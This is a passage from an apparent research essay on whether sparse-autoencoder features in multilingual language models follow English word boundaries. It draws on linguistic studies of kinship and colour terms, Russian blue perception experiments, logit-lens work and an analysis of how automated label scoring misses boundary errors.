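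$$C = \sum_i p_i\, c_i$$

Using a single word for all relatives would be extremely simple but nearly useless, while using a different word for each would be informative but hard to learn. Kemp and Regier found that most real kinship systems are close to the best compromises, which can't be made simpler without losing information. Weighting relatives by how often people talk about them also helps explain why languages are more likely to make distinctions among siblings than among a parent's siblings, a tendency linguists already knew about. People talk about siblings more.

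However, they estimated the weights from English and German text and applied them to every language. They also acknowledged that patterns of marriage and residence shape kinship words. Levinson (2012), in a commentary on the work, adds that languages inherit their systems from earlier cultures, so a system might be common partly because its ancestors were common, not only because it is efficient.

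Languages can divide a domain efficiently in many different ways, because there are many good compromises. *On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming* (2025) cites similar findings for colours and everyday objects. An English word is therefore likely to group things sensibly, but some other language is likely to have an equally sensible word that groups them differently.

### Comparing whole vocabularies

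*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) examines how often ordinary words differ in meaning across languages, which well-chosen examples can't show. It compares words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages from 10 language families. It uses meanings that are easy to translate, such as "dog", "branch" and "sad", and tests whether the translations are used alike.

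Thompson and colleagues used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which each word occurs, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The closest neighbours of the English word "beautiful" among the translatable words include "colourful", with a similarity of 0.55, "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French translations of these neighbours have similarities to *beau* of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20.

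For a meaning with a word in languages $i$ and $j$, they took the correlation between the two sets of similarities, first starting from the neighbours in $i$ and then from those in $j$. The alignment is the average:

$$a = \frac{r_{i \to j} + r_{j \to i}}{2}$$

Perfect alignment would be 1, but English words compared across two collections of English text average only 0.53, so 0.53 is a better benchmark. Words for numbers, times and close relatives had the highest alignments, between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" had 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "move" 0.14 and "branch" 0.12. Verbs, prepositions and conjunctions were the least aligned parts of speech, which is consistent with the difficulty of aligning "in" and "on".

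Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a word's concreteness and how well it aligns across languages. If words simply named groupings that everyone perceives, one would expect words for concrete things to align best. The study also found that words align better between languages whose speakers have similar cultures, as measured by 92 non-linguistic traits, even after controlling for geography and shared ancestry.

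The method compares the contexts in which words are used, so a low score does not necessarily mean that two words cover different things. "Branch" may score badly because English speakers also use it for parts of banks. When Thompson and colleagues compared their scores with people's similarity ratings for 201 Dutch and English translation pairs, the correlation was a modest 0.33. Words can also score well despite covering different things. "Aunt" is among the well-aligned words, yet languages differ a good deal in which relatives they group with aunts. The scores are therefore more useful as evidence that ordinary words differ in use than as an estimate of how many cover different things.

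*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) also uses computed word meanings, taken from Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and from English essays by 38,500 speakers of those languages. Lewis et al. found that relations between words in the same domain, such as animals, vary less across languages than relations between words in different domains. They agree with Thompson and colleagues that differences grow with cultural distance, but they found, in contrast, that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, so the role of concreteness remains unsettled.

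Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2019) studied emotion words in 2,474 languages by looking at colexification, the use of one word for two concepts, as when Hungarian *hét* means both "seven" and "week". Which emotions share a word varied widely between language families, though families from neighbouring regions were more alike. In every family, the pattern mainly reflected whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant and how much it arouses the body.

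Languages also differ in how many words they have for a subject, which linguists call lexical elaboration. The famous claim about words for snow has some truth to it, though it has often been exaggerated. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that languages of colder places are more likely to have separate words for snow and ice. Research listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography attributes this difference to people in warm places having less need to talk about either.

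The comparisons suggest that languages divide the world into words differently, but not arbitrarily. Because some patterns recur across languages, large mismatches are less likely than a few striking examples imply. Many small mismatches are still possible, and an error about where a word's meaning ends can be one of them.

### Words and thought

Discussions of these differences often conflate three claims: that languages have different lexical categories, that the categories affect how their speakers think or perceive, and that some thoughts cannot be expressed in some languages. The discussion so far has concerned only the first claim. Evidence about the second, often discussed as the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, is more contested and comes mainly from studies of colour.

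Many of the early experiments tested memory by showing participants a colour and asking them to pick it out from a pair a moment later. English speakers do better when one colour of the pair is green and the other blue than when both are green. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes a matching result for speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, who do better when the pair crosses a boundary between their own colour words, but not when it crosses an English one. However, people may remember the name as well as the colour, which would make two colours with different names easier to tell apart in memory even if language has no effect on how anyone sees them.

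Winawer and colleagues designed their 2007 experiment to avoid this. They showed three blue squares at once, one above and two below, and participants pressed a key to say which lower square matched the upper one. All the squares stayed on the screen until the answer, so there was little to remember. The 20 blues ran from light to dark, and afterwards each participant sorted them into *goluboy* and *siniy*, or into light and dark blue. The researchers used this to tell whether the two lower squares fell on opposite sides of that person's boundary.

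When the colours were close together, Russian speakers took an average of 1,164 milliseconds if the squares were on opposite sides of the boundary and 1,288 if they were on the same side. English speakers took 900 and 914. The Russian speakers' advantage across the boundary disappeared when they had to rehearse an eight-digit number during the task, but not when they had to remember a pattern in a grid. Winawer and colleagues concluded that Russian speakers use the words while they compare the colours, and that rehearsing digits blocks this. There was no advantage for colours further apart. In the condition without a second task, the Russian speakers were also less accurate across the boundary (87% against 93%), but the researchers checked for a trade-off between speed and accuracy and concluded that it couldn't explain the result.

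The result became a standard example of language influencing perception, and *Language and Color Perception* reviews similar findings, including one in which Korean speakers showed an advantage at a boundary that English lacks. But Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes questioned the Russian result. Winawer and colleagues had only four trials for each pair of colours in a condition, and their Russian participants were slower overall. If dark blues are harder to compare, and hard comparisons delay slower participants most, the dark pairs could have inflated the Russian speakers' times for squares on the same side of the Russian boundary.

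Martinovic and colleagues ran the matching task again with more trials. Neither the 17 Russian speakers in Aberdeen nor the 20 in Moscow were detectably faster across the *siniy*–*goluboy* boundary. The replication wasn't exact. The Aberdeen experiment left out five of the original 20 colours, its Russian speakers had all learned a second language by the age of seven, and the Moscow participants responded roughly twice as fast as those in 2007. A small benefit from words might appear only in slower responses, though the researchers doubt that speed is enough to explain the difference in results. They also didn't repeat the condition in which participants rehearsed digits. In the 2007 study, rehearsing digits removed the advantage but remembering a grid did not, and it isn't obvious why slow responses to dark colours would produce that pattern.

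Brain recordings from Greek speakers, whose language also has two basic blues, had seemed to offer firmer evidence. They showed an unusually large early response when the colour changed between light and dark blue, even though the task was about shape. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, repeated the procedure with 27 Russian speakers. Changes between the two blues produced no larger a response than changes between light and dark green, which share a basic word in Russian. In this and two further experiments, the early responses varied with the colours' contrast, not their names. These results count against an automatic effect of language on early perception, but they do not rule out that colour words help when a task calls for them. The case for a strong effect of language on colour perception is much weaker than it looked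 in 2007, though a modest effect in some tasks remains possible.

English speakers can use two-word phrases to divide blues almost exactly as Russian speakers do with single words. In the 2007 experiment, English speakers asked to sort the 20 colours into "light blue" and "dark blue" put the boundary at 8.6 on average, and Russian speakers sorting them into *goluboy* and *siniy* put it at 8.7. Winawer and colleagues say that the difference between the two groups is one of habit, since Russian speakers have to make the distinction whenever they name a blue, while English speakers can make it but do not have to.

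The boundary between the English phrases may be less sharp than the one between the Russian words. In the Aberdeen experiment, English speakers' answers went from evenly split to three-quarters "light" over about 2.0 steps along the range of colours, compared with 1.3 for Russian speakers. But when dark blues came up more often, the order reversed, to 0.8 steps for English speakers and 1.1 for Russian speakers. In Moscow, on a white background, the Russian boundary between light and dark blue moved by more than a step depending on which were more frequent, whereas the boundary between *goluboy* and green hardly moved. Comparing a feature's boundary with that of a Russian word would therefore require allowing for such shifts and asking several speakers about the same examples.

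Concerns about English labels depend only on languages having different lexical categories. An explainer might write "blue" where "light blue" would be more accurate, even if knowing Russian doesn't change what anyone sees and English speakers can describe every shade precisely. One can test for this by reading the explainer's labels, and human reaction times have no bearing on it.

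## Whether shared features follow English word boundaries

People often say that multilingual language models "think in English". This can mean that activations in the middle layers lie close to the model's vectors for English output words. It can also mean that the model produces English unless something in the text leads it to use another language. Or it can mean that the model's categories follow the boundaries of English words, so that it treats light and dark blue as one colour because English has one everyday word for both.

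Only the claim that shared features follow English word boundaries matters for labels. If it is true, English labels should usually fit. But most of the evidence concerns how close features are to English words, or whether models default to English output, and neither implies anything about boundaries. For example, a Russian who lives in London may start most conversations in English and still easily distinguish the two shades of blue that have separate names in Russian.

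### Reading activations as words

The evidence about closeness comes mainly from the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model normally chooses its next token by comparing the activation $\mathbf{x}$ from its final layer with an output vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. The larger the product of the two, the more probable the token:

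$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{x}}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\mathbf{u}_{t'} \cdot \mathbf{x}}}$$

The logit lens applies the same calculation to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. This gives a list of probable words for every layer.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens on Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* ("flower"), for the model to translate. The prompt contained no English. In the largest model, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first 40 of the 80 layers. The English word was then the more probable of the two until layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable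 in the last ten layers.

The pattern was similar when the model had to fill a gap in a sentence. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and it disappeared for Chinese, where the Chinese word became probable at least as early as the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary is the cause. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones, and languages with more single-token words departed further from the English-first pattern. So the lens may return English words partly because the vocabulary contains them as single tokens.

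"Do Llamas Work in English?" reports how much of each Llama-2 activation lies in the directions that the output vectors occupy. Until about layer 70, this was only around 20% of the value for a typical output vector. Most of the activation therefore has no bearing on the next word, though later layers can still use it. The paper's interpretation is that the middle layers represent concepts rather than translate everything into English, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because the model has read so much English.

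The part of the activation that the lens can't detect could easily include a distinction that English has no separate words for. Suppose one direction in a model represents how blue something is and another represents how light it is. The activation for light blue might be $(3, 2)$ and the one for dark blue $(3, -2)$. If the output vector for "blue" is $(1, 0)$, the word "blue" scores 3 in both cases. As long as no other word scores higher, the lens returns "blue" for both shades, although the model represents them differently.

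Wendler and colleagues also selected words in a way that makes such cases unlikely. They started from Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation, which excluded Chinese words that need a phrase in English. They suggest future work on concepts that share a word in one language but not in another.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, moved from single words to whole sentences. They prompted four models in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, had each model generate 720 sentences, and checked for each word whether the lens had also returned its English equivalent. In Mandarin, it had done so for 71% of the words from Gemma-2-27B, 69% from Mixtral-8x22B, 55% from Llama-3.1-70B and 41% from Aya-23-35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. (The Dutch, French and German figures are harder to interpret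 because some words, such as "water", have the same spelling in English.)

English equivalents appeared mainly for nouns and verbs. As Llama continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens returned "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns, but no English equivalents for *du* and *le*. English equivalents also rarely appeared before prepositions in Llama or Aya. This shows only that the activations weren't near an English preposition. They could still distinguish exactly the cases that "in" and "on" distinguish, so the result doesn't show that models have their own categories for prepositions, even though prepositions are among the words whose use differs most between languages.

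The language of the nearest words also changes with the training text. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model represents inputs with similar meanings close together in a space shared across languages, and that this space can be partly read in the model's dominant language. When Llama-3 processed Chinese Wikipedia text, the lens ranked the English translation of the next word above the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese words even when the text was English.

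BLOOM was trained on a fairly balanced mixture of languages and had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. But in a test with 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, BLOOM and the three other models all had more similar activations for translations than for unrelated sentences. A model can therefore represent meanings in a shared way that the lens can't show as words in any language. Inferring that Llama's categories have the boundaries of English words is no safer than inferring that BLOOM's have the boundaries of those symbols.

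Wu and colleagues applied the lens to Llama-2 at 6,923 commas in lists in Python programs. In the middle layers, the English word "and" was more probable than the token that came next. This makes sense because a comma in a list and "and" can both join items. But "and" also joins clauses, and Python's `and` operator does something else. The lens has to return something from the vocabulary, and "and" was the closest match available. It would also return the closest match for a category that fits a Russian or Korean word but no English one.

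The same researchers gave LLaVA, a model that accepts images, pictures of pure red, green, blue and black. In some middle layers, the token nearest to an image patch was the English word for its colour more than 20% of the time. All four colours have short English names, so the result can't show how the model represents categories that English doesn't name. A light blue picture would probably also have produced "blue", whether or not the model groups it with navy.

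### English as the default output

English can also have an advantage when a model turns a concept into a word. Anthropic's researchers found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they studied how it gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The shared features for largeness had stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in the other languages. To produce the French and Chinese words, the model depended more on additional features, each of which promotes a particular word in a particular language.

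Features that detected an English quotation also suppressed other features that would have made "large" less likely and its equivalents in languages such as French more likely. The researchers concluded that the shared features are genuinely multilingual, with English as the default output.

A default of this kind affects which word the model outputs, but not what the feature responds to. French *grand* can describe a large house or a tall person, but English speakers don't normally use "large" to mean tall. A feature strongly connected to the English word "large" might or might not be active on text about tall people, and the strength of the connection isn't enough to tell which.

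Schut and colleagues took a model's activations for "the capital of Canada" in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and blended them in varying proportions. The language of the answer changed, while accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages. This suggests that the fact and the output language are partly separable. Models were more likely to answer in English.

Their steering experiments are harder to reconcile with this picture. Researchers make a steering vector by subtracting one activation from another, such as the one for "hate" from the one for "love", and add it to the model's activations to push its output towards a topic. Schut and colleagues tested 72 target words and found that vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the models used a truly universal set of concepts,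 vectors from every language would work equally well, and that the models instead select content words in a space close to English.

Wu and colleagues found a smaller difference, or none. They steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative text in Spanish and Chinese, using "good" and "bad" or their translations. The English words worked about as well as the translations. The different tasks may explain some of the disagreement, since general sentiment is probably easier to convey than a specific topic. English vectors might also be better simply because the models have learned to represent English sentences more precisely. Schut and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes.

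None of these explanations requires shared features to follow English word boundaries. Steering counted as successful if the chosen word appeared in an otherwise coherent sentence, so an English vector for "animal" succeeds if the model uses *animal* in a coherent French sentence. The score doesn't depend on whether the vector also covers insects or excludes people.

### Training models without English

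One way to find out how much shared features depend on English is to train a model without any English text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, the revised version of a paper mentioned earlier. They trained one small model on equal amounts of German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and others on those four languages plus English, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text.

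They gave each feature a score for how evenly its activity is spread across languages. Let $p_l$ be the share of the text sequences activating the feature that are in language $l$. With five languages, the score is:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active only on French scores 0, one equally active on French and German scores 0.43, and one equally active on all five languages scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. The four-layer models lacked this pattern, so it seems to occur only in deeper models.

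Shared features therefore do not require English, but the overlap between English features and those for other languages rose from 77% to 84% as English's share of the training text grew. English also had fewer features that are active on most of its tokens and mark the output language, which Harrasse and colleagues interpret as another sign that it is the default. The 12-layer models had only about 178 million parameters, but the layer pattern also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model that the researchers did not train.

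Like the overlap between translations, the score doesn't show whether a feature responds to the same thing in each language.

Even a model trained without English may have features that match English words, because many English word boundaries also exist in other languages. French and German, for example, each have a single everyday word for blue, so a model trained only on them could have a single feature covering all shades of blue. Such a feature in an ordinary multilingual model would match the English word, but that wouldn't show that English is the reason. Testing whether it is would require comparing models trained on different amounts of Russian, Greek or another language with two basic words for blue.

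### Evidence about categories

A few results concern categories that English lacks. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues found a shared gender feature in a model trained mostly on English, whose nouns have no grammatical gender, although its pronouns distinguish "he" from "she". But gender is a grammatical category, so we can infer little from this result about how models group colours or relatives.

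Harrasse and colleagues mention that, in the model with 20% English, Arabic features connected *qalb* ("heart") with an older sense of "change" or "transformation", a pairing English speakers wouldn't normally make. But the features might be responding to shared letters, because Arabic words with related histories usually have consonants in common and the researchers found that their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments. These are also features for Arabic, so they don't establish anything about features shared between languages.

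Researchers have studied colour more, at first through the names that models produce. *Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References* (2018) describes a model that named colours in two languages. The researchers showed it the 330 colours of the World Color Survey and mapped which of them each word covered. The model largely kept the categories of both languages instead of averaging them, with only a few signs that one language had influenced the other.

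*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) extended this approach to general-purpose models. The models received colours as numerical codes and picked one of 15 names for each, in English or in Russian. The researchers compared these choices with those of 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers. On a measure where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, while GPT-3 scored 0.39 and 0.35. In Russian, GPT-4 also used separate categories for lighter and darker blues.

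GPT-4 can evidently make the Russian distinction, and it might do so in at least two ways. It might have a shared feature for light blue that is also active in English, although English has no single word for the feature to promote. Or it might have a shared feature for all blues and use features specific to Russian in its last layers to select *goluboy* or *siniy*. The second arrangement would resemble Zhang and colleagues' model, which copied a verb with shared parts and then added the English ending separately. Both arrangements would produce the same Russian colour names, but "blue" would be the right label for the shared feature only in the second.

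Models don't always use all of a language's colour words. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the colour words that several models use in ten languages and found smaller vocabularies outside the dominant languages. Only eight Russian colour terms were common to all the models, fewer than the twelve basic terms that Russian may have. An individual model may use more than eight, since the count includes only words that every model used.

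Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, looked inside the models. They gave six models thousands of colour descriptions that people had written, such as "dark green", and recorded the activations in every layer. One dataset had 8,521 descriptions in ten languages, each paired with the colour it described. For each language, the researchers calculated how similar the model's activations were for every pair of colours, which gives a table of similarities $K$. After centring and scaling the tables, they compared two languages, $\ell$ and $\ell'$, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

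$$\text{Congruence}(\ell, \ell') = \sum_{i,j} K_{\ell}(i,j)\, K_{\ell'}(i,j)$$

A value of 1 means that the two languages have the same pattern of similarities. For example, if red is closer to orange than to green in English, it is in Russian too. Values ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7 and were highest in the earlier layers. The researchers compared the models in the same way with CIE-LAB, a standard system in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. These values were only 0 to 0.2, so the models' colour representations matched better across languages than they matched human vision.

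Agreement declines after the early layers, whereas the earlier finding was that languages share most features in the middle. This may be because the two findings rely on different measures. Two languages can have the same pattern of similarities without sharing any features, just as a map turned upside down still shows the same distances. Short colour descriptions may also need less processing than the paragraphs that Anthropic used.

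The main difficulty with the two blues is that congruence is a single number for the whole range of colours. Moving one boundary within blue would affect only a small fraction of the pairs, and the dataset has just 200 Russian descriptions for all colours. Loyola and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations to perform colour tasks, reaching up to 96.7% accuracy on colour classification. The activations therefore contain much information about colour, but this result doesn't show that any single feature has the same boundary as the classifier's categories.

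The broadest comparison, in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (2026), goes well beyond colour to cover 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. Wang, Qin and Liu gave the words for these concepts, one at a time, to two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. For each language, they ranked all pairs of concepts by how similar the models' activations for them were, then correlated the rankings of every two languages. They report one minus the correlation, so 0 means identical rankings and 1 means unrelated ones.

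The averages were 0.910 for mBERT and 0.932 for XLM-R, which correspond to correlations of only 0.09 and 0.07. Agreement was somewhat better for a group of concepts that includes colours, numbers and tools (0.874 in mBERT) than for one covering nature and movement (0.924). The group that includes words for relatives, body parts and pronouns scored 0.900.

If these models imposed English meanings on every language, the rankings would probably agree far more closely. But the low correlations may reflect noise and spelling as much as meaning. Wang and colleagues used isolated words, which give the model no context to indicate the intended sense. They also used each model's final layer, and the studies of features suggest that final layers are highly specific to one language. Closely related languages agreed better, but they often have similar spellings, and Wang and colleagues measured relatedness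 by comparing word forms. Like Loyola and colleagues, they compared whole activations and did not examine the boundaries of individual features.

### A test with light and dark blue

A small experiment could test where the boundaries of individual features fall. It would need a multilingual model, an SAE for one of its middle layers, and English and Russian sentences about light blue and dark blue things. Schut and colleagues avoided existing SAEs because most were trained on English, so it would be better to train a new one on equal amounts of English and Russian text.

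The sentences should mostly avoid colour words, because a feature might otherwise respond to the word "light" or to the spelling of *goluboy*. "She looked up at the cloudless midday sky" and "The officer brushed the dust off his navy-issue jacket" suggest the two shades less directly. They also differ in topic, so each shade needs sentences about many different objects. Several Russian speakers should say whether they would call each object *goluboy* or *siniy*, and the researchers should drop any sentence on which the speakers disagree.

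The next step is to find features that are active on many of the blue sentences in both languages but on few sentences about red, yellow or colourless things. For each such feature, let $a_{\ell}(\text{light})$ and $a_{\ell}(\text{dark})$ be the shares of light blue and dark blue sentences in language $\ell$ on which it is active. The difference measures how sharply the feature distinguishes the shades:

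$$B_{\ell} = a_{\ell}(\text{light}) - a_{\ell}(\text{dark})$$

With 50 sentences of each kind, a feature active on 48 light blue sentences and 6 dark blue ones has $B = 0.96 - 0.12 = 0.84$. The possible results have quite different implications:

| $B$ in English | $B$ in Russian | Likely meaning of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | All blues, as in the English word |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Light blue, in both languages |
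| Near −1 | Near −1 | Dark blue, in both languages |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | All blues in English, but only light blue in Russian |

The last case would be a feature that English and Russian share, but whose boundary differs between the two languages. No single word in either language would describe it correctly.

A feature that distinguishes light from dark blue might just represent lightness, so the experiment also needs sentences about light and dark green things, since Russian has one basic word for both greens. A general lightness feature would be active on both pale blue and pale green. If the dictionary has separate features for light and dark shades of both colors, the model is probably making distinctions that are useful in any language. If it divides blue much more consistently than green, that would be better evidence of a boundary like the Russian one.

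The main part of the experiment requires 400 sentences, 50 for each combination of two colours, two shades and two languages, plus some for the other colours. Intermediate shades such as royal blue would then help to locate the boundary, and the strength of the activation would show how gradual the boundary is.

A dictionary could contain one feature for all blues and another for light blue, each needing its own label. It could also miss a distinction that the model makes. To check, researchers could train a classifier on the full activations to distinguish light from dark blue in English, then test it on Russian. If the classifier succeeds but no feature distinguishes the shades, the dictionary has missed the distinction.

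## The argument that English labels misplace a feature's boundary

Suppose the experiment with sky and navy sentences turned up a feature that is active on light blue things in both English and Russian and inactive on dark blue ones. Its English label might still be "blue". The general argument for expecting such mistakes has three premises:

1. Some features have boundaries that no English word matches.
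2. An explainer that has to write a short English label tends to choose an existing English word.
3. Scoring does not correct the resulting error.

If all of this is true, some labels will mark the boundary of an English word instead of the boundary of the feature.

The argument has a small gap. An explainer could generally prefer single words but switch to a phrase when no word fits, as people do when they describe paint colors. The argument requires the explainer to prefer single words even in those cases.

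The conclusion is also very weak, because one bad label among 131,000 would make it true. Anyone who relies on labels wants to know how common the error is. Roughly, the share of labels that contain it is

$$r = p_{\text{gap}} \times p_{\text{word}} \times p_{\text{pass}}$$

where $p_{\text{gap}}$ is the share of features whose boundary matches no English word, $p_{\text{word}}$ is the chance that the explainer gives such a feature the nearest English word anyway, and $p_{\text{pass}}$ is the chance that the wrong label gets through scoring. With values of 5%, 30% and 90%, about 1.4% of labels would be wrong in this way, or some 1,800 in a dictionary of 131,000. Those values are invented. We can estimate $p_{\text{pass}}$ from how scoring works, but the evidence on the other two is much thinner.

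### Boundaries that no English word matches

The claim that some features match no English word is literally true. EleutherAI gave the example of a feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents an explainer trained to write more precise labels, describes a feature active on the word "Hates" in film titles. English has no word for either category, but neither does Russian or Korean, so an explainer would need a phrase in any language.

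To support the argument, a study would have to identify a feature whose category has a word in some other language but only a phrase in English. None of the studies of colour or grammar in the previous section identified one.

So this premise is quite plausible, but not established. Other languages group colours, relatives and actions in ways that are useful to their speakers, and representing those groupings could help a model predict text in those languages. Larger dictionaries also tend to divide a broad feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Separate features for light and dark blue would be an ordinary example. But a dictionary could just as easily split blue into features for blue clothes, blue skies and blue paint, and then the Russian words for light and dark blue would fit no better than the English word.

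### Whether explainers fall back on English words

Explainers have room for more than a word or two. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues used asks for concise labels, but its example answer, "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", is seven words long. EleutherAI measured an average output of about 30 tokens per label in an earlier version of the pipeline. That is enough space for "light blue", so length doesn't explain why an explainer would write only "blue".

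Explainers can also describe categories that no English word covers. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature for buffers, buffs and the television character Buffy, and the explainer listed all three once its excerpts included them. The light blue feature is harder to describe because the description depends on what is missing from the excerpts.

In principle, it could do this without seeing a single inactive text. Suppose that for every 100 texts about light blue things there are 150 about dark blue ones. If the feature were active on all of them, a random active excerpt would have a 40% chance of being about light blue. The chance of getting 40 such excerpts in a row would be

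$$0.4^{40} \approx 10^{-16}$$

"Blue" fits 40 excerpts about clear skies and faded jeans, but "light blue" fits them far better. If the feature responded to all shades of blue, the chance that even ten excerpts would all be about light blue things is only about one in 10,000.

This inference only works if the excerpts come from the feature's whole range of activity. A feature for all blues might be most active on pale ones, and its 40 strongest excerpts would look like those of a light blue feature. It also isn't clear that language models make this inference when they write labels. The excerpts may make them less likely to do so, because an English text about a faded shirt will often include the word "blue" and seldom the phrase "light blue". An explainer that looks for a word its excerpts have in common will find "blue". This seems the most likely way for an English word boundary to get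 into a label, and it would happen even if labels could be any length.

Better evidence supports Ma and colleagues' complaint that labels tend to be too broad. EleutherAI had a language model write ten texts from each of 300 labels for GPT-2 features. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the ten texts activated the feature. Either the labels left out necessary context or the model wrote poor examples.

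*SAEExplainer* describes a feature whose Neuronpedia label left out context. The label referred to web development instructions, and texts written from it didn't activate the feature at all. Texts written from a more precise label, which mentioned the programming language Dart and some of its components, activated the feature very strongly. The paper presents this example as a showcase for its own method, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

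*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 that mainly responds to informal French, but that an explainer labelled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The researchers' system then tested the label on texts that should activate the feature and on similar ones that shouldn't, and revised it four times. All four revised labels mention French and ranked above the original.

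The overall results are not evidence for Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's suggestion that revision mainly adds missing constraints and narrows labels that are too broad, though it may do so. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. The results for the two stronger models are close to that level, and with GPT-4o mini the original came first more often than chance would predict.

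None of these errors shows an explainer choosing an English word because English lacked a better one. English has names for Dart and French, and the explainers didn't use them. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that labels are often too broad, but the more specific claim that their boundaries match those of English words is still a guess.

### Why random test texts miss the error

The premise about scoring is the easiest to check, because it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a collection of 100,000 texts has 100 about light blue things, 150 about dark blue things and the rest about neither. The feature is active on exactly the 100 light blue texts. A scorer gets the label and 100 test texts, 50 active and 50 inactive, and predicts which ones activate the feature. This test size is realistic, since *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 active texts and 50 random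 inactive ones per feature. For simplicity, assume the scorer applies every label perfectly.

Both "blue" and "light blue" lead to the right answer on all 50 active texts. They differ only on dark blue texts, and the expected number of those among 50 random inactive texts is

$$50 \times \frac{150}{99{,}900} \approx 0.08$$

About 93% of such tests contain no dark blue text, so both labels score 100%. In a test that contains one, "blue" scores 99%.

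The result is completely different if the researchers choose 25 of the 50 inactive texts because they are about dark blue things. "Blue" now leads to 25 wrong answers out of 100. More generally, if $q$ is the share of inactive test texts that a label wrongly covers, a label that covers all the active texts scores

$$S = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

| Inactive test texts | Score for "blue" | Score for "light blue" |
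|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 99.9% on average | 100% |
| 25 dark blue, 25 about neither | 75% | 100% |
| 50 dark blue | 50% | 100% |

The label and the feature are the same in every row, so a score is weak evidence about the feature's boundary unless one knows which inactive texts were used to compute it.

A much larger random test would help only a little. It would take 666 random inactive texts to get one dark blue text on average. Even on the full 100,000 texts, the label "blue" would be right 99.85% of the time, although the feature is active on only 40% of the texts about blue things. Real scorers also make mistakes. With 200 test texts and a typical accuracy of about 75%, scores vary by around three percentage points by chance, while the expected difference between "blue" and "light blue" is less than a tenth of a point.

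If the scores are tied, the choice between the labels may well depend on length. Paulo and colleagues plan to favour shorter labels in future scores. Such a score, computed with random inactive texts, would rank "blue" higher.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* made a similar calculation in 2023 about OpenAI's original scores for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The score came from ten texts, five with the strongest activity and five random ones. If a share $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the random texts does is

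$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the error has a 0.5% chance of being visible. Otherwise the label can get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about half of what it covers.

The researchers therefore based their test texts on the labels, by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence. For "blue", such a list would probably include "navy", so this method can find boundary errors that nobody anticipated. They applied it to 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neuron was active on only 64% of the sentences that its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the texts on which the neuron was active. These results had almost no correlation with the original scores (−0.1), although a correlation is hard to detect when all the scores are high.

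These errors were often much cruder than a misplaced boundary. One neuron labelled "color-related words" was active in a sentence about a violet and pink sky and inactive in one about magenta flowers, but it was also active in a sentence about a woman who opened her own bakery. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, and SAE features should do so less, so we can't use the 64% and 50% to judge how accurate feature labels are.

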